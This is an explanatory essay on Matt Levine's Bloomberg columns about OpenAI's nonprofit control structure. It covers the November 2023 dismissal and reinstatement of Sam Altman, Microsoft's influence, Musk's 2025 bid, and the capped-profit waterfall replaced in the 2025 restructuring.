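# Matt Levine on whether a nonprofit mission can bind a commercial AI lab

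## OpenAI's structure and the firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. By November 2023 it had grown a business worth $86 billion on paper, but the charity's board still controlled that business and had the legal power to put the good of humanity ahead of the investors. On 17 November the board used that power to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had voted him out lost their seats. The episode raised the question of how far a public purpose in an AI company's founding documents can bind a business that depends on investors' money and on staff who are free to leave.

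Matt Levine, a columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, has often returned to that question. Harvard Magazine's *Matt Levine's Bloomberg Finance Column Makes Money Funny* (2025) recounts that he spent about two years at the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen and Katz and four at Goldman Sachs, where his desk sold companies derivatives tied to their own shares. He left for a Wall Street blog in 2011. His newsletter, Money Stuff, now has about 500,000 readers and explains the deals and contracts behind a few of the day's financial stories, often through invented dialogue. He writes about OpenAI as a case in corporate governance, meaning who gets to make an organisation's decisions and on whose behalf, and is not an AI safety researcher.

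### A charity on top of a company

Levine (2025), in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*, sets out what he calls his "dumb simple model" of OpenAI. A nonprofit with a mission controls OpenAI. A for-profit company employs the staff, raises the money, and builds and sells the AI models. Its ownership is complicated because employees, venture capitalists and Microsoft have claims on different cash flows from its future profits, and until recently all of those claims were capped. Levine wrote this in May 2025, but it also describes rather well the OpenAI of November 2023, when the board fired Altman.

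The nonprofit parent was OpenAI, Inc., a public charity under American tax law that was renamed the OpenAI Foundation in an October 2025 restructuring. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, is safe and benefits humanity. The parent's board formally controlled everything beneath it, with the legal right to appoint and dismiss directors and executives.

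This control was unusual because of the duty the directors owed. Directors of any corporation owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for someone or something other than themselves. In an ordinary company, they owe it to the shareholders, who can enforce it by voting directors out or suing them. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties to the purposes of the charity, as the *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) explains. Typically only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue over a breach. In *OpenAI: Nonprofit governance* (21 November 2023), Levine asked whom such a board answers to and suggested first "no one?" and then the directors' own consciences.

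OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Until then it had relied on donations, which totaled $130.5 million according to *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter in which lawyers, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees opposed a later restructuring. But in its announcement of the new company, OpenAI (2019) said it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing power and in hiring and keeping talented people. Investors would want the prospect of a return on that much money, and a charity cannot sell shares in itself. So OpenAI set up a company that could sell them, moved most of its staff there, and put the nonprofit's board in charge of it.

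OpenAI called the result a "capped-profit" company. Each investor agreed in advance on a maximum return, and anything the stake earned beyond that went to the nonprofit parent. The maximum was 100 times the investment for the first round, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. If a first-round investment of $10 million earned $3 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. Most start-up investments never return close to 100 times, so the cap mattered only if OpenAI became extremely profitable. Its founders had that possibility in mind. If OpenAI succeeded, they expected it to generate orders of magnitude more value than it would owe its investors and staff.

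Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. Every investor and employee agreed in writing that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, came before their financial interests.

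By 2023 several more legal entities stood between the nonprofit parent and OpenAI Global, LLC, the company Microsoft invested in. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes each of them. The nonprofit's board controlled every entity in the chain, including OpenAI Global.

### Microsoft and the warning to investors

Microsoft was by far the largest investor. It started with $1 billion and had committed about $13 billion by the time of the firing, much of it in credits for its own cloud computing service. In return it received a capped share of future profits but no board seat. OpenAI's directors could make decisions without consulting Microsoft, as a governance specialist told Fortune (2023) that week.

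Microsoft did, however, hold a perpetual licence to all of OpenAI's intellectual property short of AGI, according to *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain*, which the technology newsletter Stratechery published during the crisis. The licence included the source code and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Microsoft had also built OpenAI's models into its own products, from Windows to Office. The exception for AGI favoured the nonprofit, because the board could decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and from then on Microsoft's licence would not cover the new technology.

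OpenAI was open with investors about this. OpenAI Global's operating agreement stated that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to try. It advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" and added that it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". In his column *Who Owns OpenAI?* (21 October 2024), Levine called this passage "an absolutely perfect thing to write in a financial model" and regretted that he had never tried the line on a client at Goldman.

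The warning is serious if it is read as a contract term, because investors who signed had accepted that the board could put the mission first and leave them with nothing.

### Why the founders wanted it

In 2015 the leading AI company was DeepMind, which Google owned. OpenAI's founders, among them Altman, Elon Musk and Greg Brockman, thought that a company answerable to shareholders should not build what might become the most powerful technology in history. *Not for Private Gain* collects their statements from those years. Altman said in 2017 that OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". By 2020 he was arguing that the profits from AGI could be so large that no single group of investors should have them.

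They worried that the most profitable course might not be the safe one. If a company's directors shelve a model that would earn a great deal but might do great harm, shareholders can replace them. A board with no shareholders and a legal duty to the mission could keep the model shelved, however much money its funders lost. The Charter went further, promising that if another safety-minded project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping.

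Altman was still making this case six months before he was fired. Testifying to Congress in May 2023, he listed the safeguards: a charity was the principal entity and fully controlled the subsidiary, the directors had a fiduciary duty to the mission, most of them were independent, and the caps on profit were binding. "The Nonprofit's principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors," he said.

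Stratechery had suggested years earlier that the founders had a less flattering motive, and that nonprofit status was largely a way to recruit idealistic researchers whom Google could outbid on salary and data. The founding announcement lends this some support, since it includes the hope that the goal and the structure are "what matters most to the best in the field". The two accounts are compatible, and both appear in an email Altman wrote in 2015, before OpenAI was founded. He proposed that the technology should belong to the world through a nonprofit, while the people working on it would get "startup-like compensation" if it succeeded.

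### The board in November 2023

The nonprofit's board had eight members in March 2019. By November 2023 three outside directors had left and one had joined, leaving six. Altman, Brockman, who chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, worked at OpenAI. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The outsiders lacked a majority, so they could dismiss Altman only if one of the employees joined them.

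Meanwhile, many employees owned equity in the for-profit subsidiary, and OpenAI was preparing a sale in which they could cash in some of it at an $86 billion valuation.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever sided with the three outsiders, and the board dismissed Altman. OpenAI (2023) said that a board review had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman was removed as chair and was supposed to keep his job, but he resigned. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the decision about a minute before the public did.

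The board gave no examples, then or in the days that followed, and many observers saw a fight between people who feared AI and people who wanted to sell it. The board's statement doesn't mention safety, and *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a post from a Columbia Law School blog, reads the dismissal as the act of directors who were losing their ability to supervise the chief executive. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that a later independent review reached a similar conclusion, attributing the decision to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about AI safety. One of the departed directors did connect the firing to the mission, saying the aim had been to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission", as quoted in the *Harvard Law Review* chapter. The two explanations are compatible, since a board that can't believe what its chief executive tells it can't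 supervise the mission either. But it is easy to misremember the case as an attempt to stop a particular dangerous model, which it was not.

**Saturday 18 and Sunday 19 November.** Altman negotiated over a return, and Murati pressed for it from inside the company. On Sunday the board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Shortly before midnight in California, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, "together with colleagues", to lead a new AI research team.

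On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's employees published an open letter to the board. They demanded that all the directors resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman, and said they might otherwise leave for the new Microsoft team, where Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. In an early count, 505 of about 700 employees had signed, and by the next day Levine wrote that virtually all of them had. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days before, also signed, and said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in it. The signatories also accused the board of telling OpenAI's leadership that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", an accusation Levine took up at once.

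Nadella gave interviews the same day. He told Bloomberg that he wanted changes to OpenAI's governance and that "surprises are bad", but that he would not stand in the way if Altman went back to his old job. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were trying to bring Altman back. By that night, an OpenAI vice-president had told staff in a memo that "intense discussions" were under way and would resume in the morning.

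**Tuesday 21 November.** Even Shear, whom the directors had appointed and who was chief executive for two days, threatened to resign unless they produced evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is Out In*, a review of the leadership changes. Late that evening OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive, with a new initial board.

News of the agreement spread on Wednesday 22 November, and Altman and Bret Taylor, the new chair, later set out the terms in separate messages to staff. Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined the board. Of the four directors behind the dismissal, D'Angelo kept his seat and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Neither Altman nor Brockman got a seat on the initial board. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, got a non-voting observer, more representation than it had before. Altman told staff that OpenAI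 had not lost a single employee. The nonprofit parent still had the same formal control over the business as on the morning of 17 November.

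## Levine's argument: why the board's legal control was not enough

Levine made most of his argument before anyone knew how the fight would end. His column of 20 November 2023 appeared when Altman seemed to be on his way to Microsoft and most of the staff were threatening to follow him. The next day's column, *OpenAI: Nonprofit governance*, came out hours before the agreement that brought Altman back. Only the column of 27 November appeared after the outcome was known.

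### Control of a company that everyone can leave

The core of the argument is in the 20 November column, parts of which Aspan (2023), in *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash*, quoted the following day. Put in order, and filled out from what Levine wrote on the Tuesday, it goes like this:

1. The board had all the governance rights and the investors had none. It could dismiss the chief executive without asking Microsoft, and it did.
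2. Those rights covered legal entities. The board could keep running OpenAI forever, Levine wrote, "as a technical matter of controlling the relevant legal entities".
3. The entities were worth something because of money and people, and the board owned neither. The investors had the money. The staff did the work, and they could quit.
4. By Monday the staff had somewhere to go, because Microsoft had hired Altman and promised jobs to anyone who followed.
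5. So by using its right to dismiss Altman, the board could end up controlling an empty company. If everyone left for Microsoft, Levine asked, "what is the point of continuing to control OpenAI?"

The last step is conditional. It needs nearly everyone to leave, and on that Monday most of the staff had only threatened to.

Aspan took the argument to mean that Microsoft had implicit control of OpenAI and that the side with the money usually wins, which is a bit stronger than what Levine wrote. Microsoft's $13 billion did not prevent the firing on Friday, but it mattered a great deal by Monday because it could pay for several hundred researchers to continue their work elsewhere. According to California Insider, Nadella testified in 2026 that he made the offer to keep OpenAI from imploding entirely and taking Microsoft's investment with it. He may well have meant it as a rescue, but it also made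 the staff's threat believable.

Levine also told a story in which the structure works, and the programmer Simon Willison (2023) posted an extract the day it appeared. In the extract, the investors wail and gnash their teeth, but they agreed to the terms and have "no legal recourse". OpenAI's new chief executive and its nonprofit board write them a cheque for their capped return, say "bye", and go back to running the company for the benefit of humanity. The extract ends with the line "And capitalism came to an end", after a carefully governed superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) has solved all of humanity's problems and nobody wants for anything or needs any Microsoft products.

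The story is a joke, but nobody in it breaks a contract. OpenAI's cap on returns, the board's right to choose the chief executive and the warning to treat an investment like a donation really did allow for this ending. The timing makes it a fantasy. When the board in the story says goodbye to its investors, it no longer needs their money, and none of the engineers has walked out. The real board had to use its rights years earlier, while OpenAI still needed billions of dollars' worth of computing power and nearly all of its staff.

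### The staffing problem

The investors mattered because of money, but that doesn't explain why about 700 people at an organisation with a safety mission sided almost unanimously against the directors in charge of that mission. Levine's explanation, published on 21 November, starts with hiring.

Suppose a nonprofit wants to be the first to build AGI, but only if it can do so safely. It has to hire people talented and driven enough to get there first, and those people will probably be keener on AI than the mission calls for. People who are very nervous about AGI probably won't be the first to build it. So the nonprofit hires the good developers, and the board has to "keep a watchful eye on them".

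Levine thought it natural that the developers would resent this. He imagined a researcher who comes in every day excited to do cutting-edge work, succeeds at it, and then hears from the board that "this edge is too cutting". The staff saw the outside directors as people who worried about AI safety, didn't work at OpenAI, and were meddling in research and internal politics they didn't really understand. Levine granted that this "kind of is the job of a nonprofit board".

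OpenAI's staff also had equity at stake. They were about to sell shares, on top of pay that could reach millions of dollars a year. Levine thought that if the mission required the board to make those shares worthless, doing so might be noble of the directors but would be "rough on the staff". Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, put more weight on the equity in the interview *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*. She said that of course the employees wanted Altman back, since they all had an interest in the for-profit. OpenAI had moved the nonprofit's original employees into the subsidiary, which left few people besides the directors to stand up for the nonprofit.

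In their letter, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced in full, the staff accuse the directors of incompetence and say that the way the board dismissed Altman "undermined our mission and company". They ask for a different board, with two new lead independent directors "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", but not for an end to nonprofit control. They give neither enthusiasm nor money as a reason. The same letter might have come from people protecting their shares or from people who sincerely thought the directors were wrecking a good organisation, so it is only weak evidence for Levine's account of their motives.

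Some of the staff did join for the mission. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified in Elon Musk's 2026 lawsuit against the company that the mission had attracted her. While she worked there, she saw the company turn from research towards commercial products. In 2024 she learned that OpenAI was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of AGI, and she left because she saw no other job there doing the work she wanted. If her case is typical, the staffing problem gets worse with time, because the employees most likely to side with a cautious board are also the most likely to leave.

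### A mission that can require destroying the company

To the staff's accusation that the board thought destroying OpenAI "would be consistent with the mission", Levine replied "Yes!"

Levine reasoned that OpenAI's mission is to build AGI only if AGI is safe. If it isn't, the people in charge should "delete the code and burn down the building", and doing so would fulfil the mission. Somebody has to decide whether AGI is safe, and Levine thought it had to be the board, because the staff are there to do the work and would be too conflicted to destroy it.

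The remark in the letter is a claim about what the mission permits. It can be a correct reading of the charity's purpose and still be a bad description of what was needed in November 2023. Levine added that the board might be wrong about the facts, and the directors had not said publicly that OpenAI had built anything dangerous.

Levine also did not think the board was right. The directors "really are outside kibbitzers", he wrote, meaning onlookers who offer unwanted advice. Forced to choose between staff who knew what they were talking about but liked building AI and outsiders who leaned sceptical, he guessed he would "bet on the staff being right". He called treating OpenAI as a nonprofit "arguably a silly way to look at the situation", because hardly anybody had done so for years.

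Levine raised another, possibly more serious, doubt in brackets. If the board's job is to prevent rogue AI, destroying OpenAI probably won't do it, because there are "competitors who will gleefully hire the staff". The staff's freedom to leave therefore makes the directors' control hard to use, and also means that closing the company would mostly move the work elsewhere. Microsoft's licence already covered OpenAI's source code and model weights, so deleting them might not have achieved much either.

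So a director who cared only about the mission could have had a good reason to give in, because the alternative was the same researchers building the same technology inside Microsoft, with no charity in control. But this depends on whether the mission needs enormous computing power. Campbell accepted under cross-examination that commercial AI products require it, but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". If she is right, a much smaller OpenAI under a firm board could still have done something useful. But it would have been very unlikely to be the first to build AGI, which is how Levine described the goal.

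### What he concluded after Altman's return

In *OpenAI Is Still an $86 Billion Nonprofit* (27 November 2023), Levine recalled that ten days earlier there had been willing buyers and sellers at an $86 billion valuation. Then, for a while, OpenAI was apparently worth nothing. Several investors were loudly saying they would write their shares down to zero, and Microsoft looked set to hire most of the staff without paying OpenAI or its other investors for them. By Levine's argument, the company that the board still legally controlled would have been worth roughly zero without its staff.

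Levine thought that with Altman back, OpenAI might be worth either less or more than $86 billion, in both cases "for governance reasons". It might be worth less because investors had now seen how badly things could go. He had suggested on the Tuesday, before the settlement, that the lesson might be "don't invest in nonprofits at an $86 billion valuation". But the weaknesses had always been there, and investors had presumably priced them in. Now that Altman had "won his power struggle and cemented his control", OpenAI might be worth more, since it would be less "nonprofit-y" and friendlier to investors.

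The higher price fits better with what he had written the week before. If the board's rights were so hard to use, investors had less to fear from them. OpenAI's value had reached $852 billion by the end of the 2026 trial, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but its business had grown so much by then that the figure is weak evidence about governance.

"Cemented his control" seems to fit better in hindsight than it did at the time. Altman then had no seat on the new board, which had the same legal right to dismiss him as the old one and included D'Angelo, who had voted to fire him. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the directors had full confidence in Altman and were returning him to the board. They also elected three new directors, set up a whistleblower hotline and created a committee on mission and strategy. Campbell testified that she had worried after the firing that the new directors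 lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

### Did the board just handle it badly?

An obvious reply to Levine is that the directors botched the firing, and that a competent board with the same powers might have won.

There is good evidence that the old board botched Altman's dismissal. In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review it. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm went through more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. It found that the old board had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

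The board also had evidence that it never showed the staff. Sutskever testified at the Musk trial that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year and had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Some of it was in seventy pages of Slack messages, which he sent as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* (2026), a commentary on a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The employees complained in their letter that despite many requests the board had "never provided any written evidence".

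Altman, meanwhile, set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco. He told the New Yorker that he was on calls for more than twelve hours a day. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". If the board had explained itself on the Friday, it might have kept a good part of the staff, and Levine's argument depends on nearly all of them being ready to leave.

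Sutskever's behaviour is hard to explain this way, though. He already knew the evidence, having written a memo to the board that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He still signed the letter calling for Altman's return, and Fortune (2026) reported his testimony that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed. So one of the four directors who voted for the dismissal gave way to the threat of an exodus, even though he knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone.

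The others held out a little longer. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) cited a person with direct knowledge of the talks as saying the board was prepared to test whether employees would really quit. Late that same Tuesday, the board agreed to take Altman back.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a *Harvard Law Review* chapter, makes the structural case in general terms. OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival lab that former OpenAI staff founded, both tried to limit how far shareholders could push them towards profit, but neither limited the power of other stakeholders. The chapter predicts that both companies will probably drift towards maximising profit as a result, though one badly managed firing isn't enough evidence to establish such a broad prediction.

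Better preparation would probably have changed how many people were willing to leave, but that number would still have mattered. The directors had a clear legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but for the dismissal to last, they would have had to win over several hundred employees with shares to sell.

### Was it a test of a safety check?

One can also argue that the episode reveals little about AI safety, because the directors and Altman were not fighting about safety. Levine at first assumed they were. Tynan's *The future of AI is the revenge of Clippy* quoted him that week as writing that the board "apparently" thought Altman was commercialising ChatGPT and other products too aggressively, and feared that this made a rogue AI more likely.

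According to OpenAI's summary, however, WilmerHale concluded that the board fired Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. Toner said much the same under oath in 2026. She testified that there was "no one single cause", but a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and candour and his resistance to board oversight. Control of the board was also at stake, since Altman had tried in autumn 2023 to get Toner removed over an academic paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's.

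People disagree about how far to trust WilmerHale. Farrow says in the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth* that the firm delivered its findings only in oral briefings, and that the public received only a press release of about 800 words. Mowshowitz calls the investigation "mostly fake" and thinks its purpose was to clear Altman and get back to business. But the summary does not entirely favour Altman. It says that the old board's public statement was accurate and that the dismissal was within its discretion, though his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024). The summary's account of the motive also largely matches that of Toner, who had no reason to favour Altman, so the finding that no particular safety concern triggered the firing is probably right.

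Safety may still have had something to do with it. McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure relied on OpenAI's leaders to keep the board informed, and that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". They were increasingly unsure that they were meaningfully overseeing the business, at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to get much higher. In one example from The New Yorker, which Mowshowitz quotes, Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before finishing a mandatory safety review, and Altman did not mention it during many hours of briefing the board. McCauley found out when an employee took her aside as she was leaving a meeting.

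David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit board can't accept a chief executive who skips a safety review and misleads people about it, even if the model turns out to be safe. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming facts they had yet to prove. Musk went on to lose the case. But the principle seems sound, because directors who learn about safety failures by accident can't decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

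Nobody can be sure how the staff would have reacted if the board had been trying to stop a dangerous model. Levine's staffing problem suggests they would have reacted badly, because stopping would have threatened the work they loved and the shares they hoped to sell. But directors can demonstrate that a model is dangerous, whereas the case against Altman was an accumulation of small incidents, each easy to dismiss. A shelved model is also easier for employees to accept than the loss of the person who runs the company. Some employees who were ready to follow Altman to Microsoft might have accepted a delayed product, particularly if they had seen the test results themselves.

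## How Levine compares OpenAI with ordinary charities and companies

### The homeless charity

On 21 November 2023 Levine asked his readers to set aside OpenAI's $86 billion start-up and consider the charity that controlled it. A charity's staff answer to its board, which has no shareholders to answer to. Levine thought the staff often care more about the mission than the board does, since they work on it all day, while the directors are "fancy outsiders with other jobs". But the staff also have rent and student loans to pay, whereas the directors are comfortable enough financially to care only about the mission.

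Levine gave the example of a charity that feeds homeless people and can spend its next dollar on food or salaries. He thought it possible, though not obvious, that the staff would want the raise and the board would want the food. In that case, the charity has what economists call agency costs, which arise when people hired to pursue a goal use some of the money or effort for goals of their own. Part of a board's job is to keep those costs down. The two sides may also disagree about who is failing to serve the mission. Levine cited the journalist Ryan Grim's reporting on progressive advocacy groups, where leaders thought the staff were using the mission as cover for workplace grievances, and staff thought managers were exploiting their commitment to it.

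Levine called OpenAI's trouble "a standard and real problem in nonprofit governance", but the stakes were very different. If the homeless charity's staff win the argument, they get slightly better pay and the charity still feeds people. At OpenAI, the mission might require the board to stop the work that made the staff's shares valuable. A charity can often settle a pay dispute with a modest raise, but OpenAI's board seems to have had nothing to offer its staff for their shares except a buyout, which it didn't have the money for.

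Levine added in an aside that a nonprofit usually needs its staff more than its directors, who are fairly easy to replace. At many charities the directors are also big donors and fundraisers, but OpenAI's were not. Its outside directors therefore lacked the bargaining power, beyond a vote, that comes from bringing in a good part of the budget.

### Twitter's one question

In February 2025, a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. *Sure Elon Musk Might Buy OpenAI* (Levine, 2025) began with Musk's earlier takeover of Twitter. Musk offered about $44 billion in spring 2022, and Twitter's directors met their bankers to discuss "exactly one question", which was whether the offer was more than Twitter was worth on its own or in a competing deal. They concluded that shareholders would not do better, and accepted. Many of Twitter's employees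 and users were sad about this, but their feelings had no bearing on the question.

The board of an ordinary company can judge a takeover bid by its price, because the money goes to the shareholders, who can spend it on whatever they like. Price alone wasn't enough for OpenAI, because Musk's $97.4 billion would have gone to a charity, whose directors would have had to consider what it could do for the mission. Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* pointed out that nobody can technically buy a nonprofit, and assumed that Musk wanted what the nonprofit owned, which was control of the business and all the profits above the investors' caps. The money would have paid for an enormous amount of safety research. But if the mission depended on a careful board having the last word over OpenAI, the charity would have sold that control to the owner of a rival AI company,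 xAI, and might never have got it back. A higher bid would have paid for more research without solving that problem.

A director who accepted Levine's argument of November 2023 might still have been tempted by Musk's $97.4 billion offer. If the board can't use its control without driving out the staff, that is a lot of money to get for it. Musk would have had the same difficulty, since staff who had threatened to leave with Altman could have done so again.

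Price also mattered for a legal reason. OpenAI was planning to free the business from the nonprofit's control, and tax law requires a charity's assets to stay in the charitable sector. Lincoln Daily News' *Elon Musk-led group proposes buying OpenAI for $97.4 billion* reported that some experts thought the business would have to pay fair market value for anything it took over. The board could refuse Musk's bid for the sake of the mission, but his offer would have made it hard to defend selling the same assets to Altman's side for much less.

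Altman replied almost at once that OpenAI would buy Twitter for $9.74 billion instead, and Musk called him a swindler (Fortune, 2025). 80,000 Hours' *Elon tries to crash OpenAI's party* said Altman's reply was probably a legal mistake, because the decision belonged to the nonprofit's board, acting at arm's length from the company he ran. The podcast said the board might refuse if Musk lacked the money, competition law blocked the purchase, or he insisted on incompetent directors, though it wasn't clear that any of these was true. OpenAI's formal answer, quoted in Improve the News Foundation's *Will Musk buy OpenAI* (2025), was that the bid was "not in the best interest of OAI's mission", a reason Twitter's directors could hardly have given their shareholders. Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's board, had also chaired Twitter's when it sold to Musk.

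### The profit waterfall

Even the financial half of what Musk wanted was hard to value, because OpenAI divided its profits in an unusual way. Levine had worked through the division in *Who Owns OpenAI?* in October 2024, when OpenAI wanted to turn Microsoft's claim into ordinary stock and the two companies had to agree on how much. Finance people call such an arrangement a waterfall: profit fills one layer, then spills into the next, and each layer has its own rules about who gets paid. Using figures from the Wall Street Journal, Levine listed four layers:

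1. The first $194 million goes to early investors.
2. Of the next $17.3 billion, Microsoft gets 75%, and early investors and employees get 25%.
3. Of the layer after that, Microsoft gets 49%, employees 41%, other investors 8% and the nonprofit 2%.
4. Once the investors have reached their caps, the nonprofit gets everything.

Levine didn't know Microsoft's cap, so he couldn't say where the third layer ended. For illustration, he assumed a cap of ten times the $13.75 billion Microsoft had invested, or $137.5 billion. Microsoft would get about $13 billion of that from the second layer and need another $124.5 billion from the third. At 49 cents on the dollar, that would take about $254 billion of profit. The third layer would therefore run from $17.5 billion to roughly $272 billion, and Microsoft would get nothing beyond that.

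Investors had just valued OpenAI at $157 billion, and Levine used this as a crude estimate of all its future profits. On that estimate, Microsoft would get $13 billion from the second layer and 49% of the remaining $139.5 billion, for a total of about $81.3 billion, or 51.8% of the profits. Its share would be 73.5% if OpenAI made only $10 billion. If OpenAI made $1 trillion, Microsoft would reach its cap and get 13.75%.

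Levine imagined the two sides' bankers arguing over Microsoft's share of OpenAI. Microsoft's bankers at Morgan Stanley would insist that OpenAI was never going to make that much, so Microsoft deserved about 75% of the stock. OpenAI's bankers at Goldman would reply that profits were going to be "absolutely astronomical" and Microsoft should be happy with 10%.

Levine calculated only Microsoft's share, but the nonprofit's share follows from his assumptions. If OpenAI earns $157 billion in total profit, the nonprofit gets 2% of $139.5 billion, or about $2.8 billion. If OpenAI earns $1 trillion, the nonprofit gets 2% of the whole third layer, about $5 billion, plus all $728 billion above that layer. That comes to about $733 billion, or 73% of the total.

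Levine called his own maths very crude, and the simplification greatly affects the estimate of the nonprofit's claim. A valuation of $157 billion is an average over many possible futures. In an extreme case, OpenAI might have a 15.7% chance of making $1 trillion and otherwise make nothing. The average would still be $157 billion, but the nonprofit's claim would be worth about $115 billion on average, and Microsoft's less than $22 billion. The same valuation is therefore consistent with a nonprofit claim worth $3 billion or $115 billion, depending on how likely very large payoffs are. Musk's $97.4 billion offer, which would also have bought control, falls between the two.

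### From the waterfall to ordinary stock

OpenAI replaced the waterfall in October 2025. Everyone now holds the same kind of stock, which rises and falls in proportion to the company's value. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft received roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%.

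The table applies Levine's waterfall and the new percentages to the same total profits. The comparison is rough because new investors bought stakes after his column and before the restructuring.

| Total profit | Nonprofit, waterfall | Nonprofit, 26% | Microsoft, waterfall | Microsoft, 27% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0 | $2.6 billion | $7.4 billion | $2.7 billion |
| $157 billion | $2.8 billion | $41 billion | $81 billion | $42 billion |
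| $360 billion | $94 billion | $94 billion | $137.5 billion | $97 billion |
| $1 trillion | $733 billion | $260 billion | $137.5 billion | $270 billion |

On these assumptions, the nonprofit does better with stock if OpenAI's total profits stay below about $360 billion, and worse if they go above that. Its old claim was much like a financial option, almost worthless unless OpenAI did extraordinarily well, in which case it would be worth more than everyone else's claims combined. The nonprofit exchanged this for a steady share of profits, whatever their size. Microsoft accepted a smaller share in ordinary outcomes and got rid of the cap on its profits.

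The swap also changed the incentives of the nonprofit's directors. Under the waterfall, moderate commercial success brought the charity almost nothing, so holding back a profitable product cost it very little. Now each dollar of profit the company forgoes costs the charity about 26 cents. OpenAI presents this as an advantage, "aligning long-term incentives around impact and growth". The advantage is less clear if the board's job is sometimes to limit growth. The old claim had its own problem, though, because it worked like an option, which gains value from risk, and so was an odd asset for a charity whose mission is safety.

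The Foundation's control comes from a special share that is separate from its 26% stake. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell the entire stake and still choose the company's directors. But the Foundation did lose the exception that kept AGI out of Microsoft's licence. Under the new deal, Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI models, through 2032, according to Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*.

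### Was it a fair trade?

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argues that the nonprofit gave up most of what it owned. Even assuming it kept as much control as before, which he doubts, he estimates that it lost more than $250 billion and thinks one could plausibly argue for more than $500 billion. Many newspapers called the deal a win for the nonprofit because OpenAI's earlier plan would have left it with much less. Mowshowitz compares that win to talking a mugger down to half your money.

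Mowshowitz relies partly on Levine's figure of $272 billion for the point where the caps took effect. Under Levine's layers, a loss of $250 billion corresponds to total profits of about $700 billion, and a loss of $500 billion to a little over $1 trillion. Mowshowitz thinks most of the money OpenAI might ever make would come from futures where it earns more than $1 trillion. If he's right, the rest of his case mostly follows.

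Other adjustments make the trade look better for the nonprofit. Mowshowitz thinks Levine's $272 billion threshold was too low, and a higher one means the nonprofit starts collecting later. Levine wrote in May 2025 that every investor's returns had been capped "until recently", so at least some newer investors would presumably have shared in the profits above the threshold. Both points shrink the nonprofit's loss if OpenAI's profits are more modest, but the trade is still a bad one if OpenAI makes several trillion dollars.

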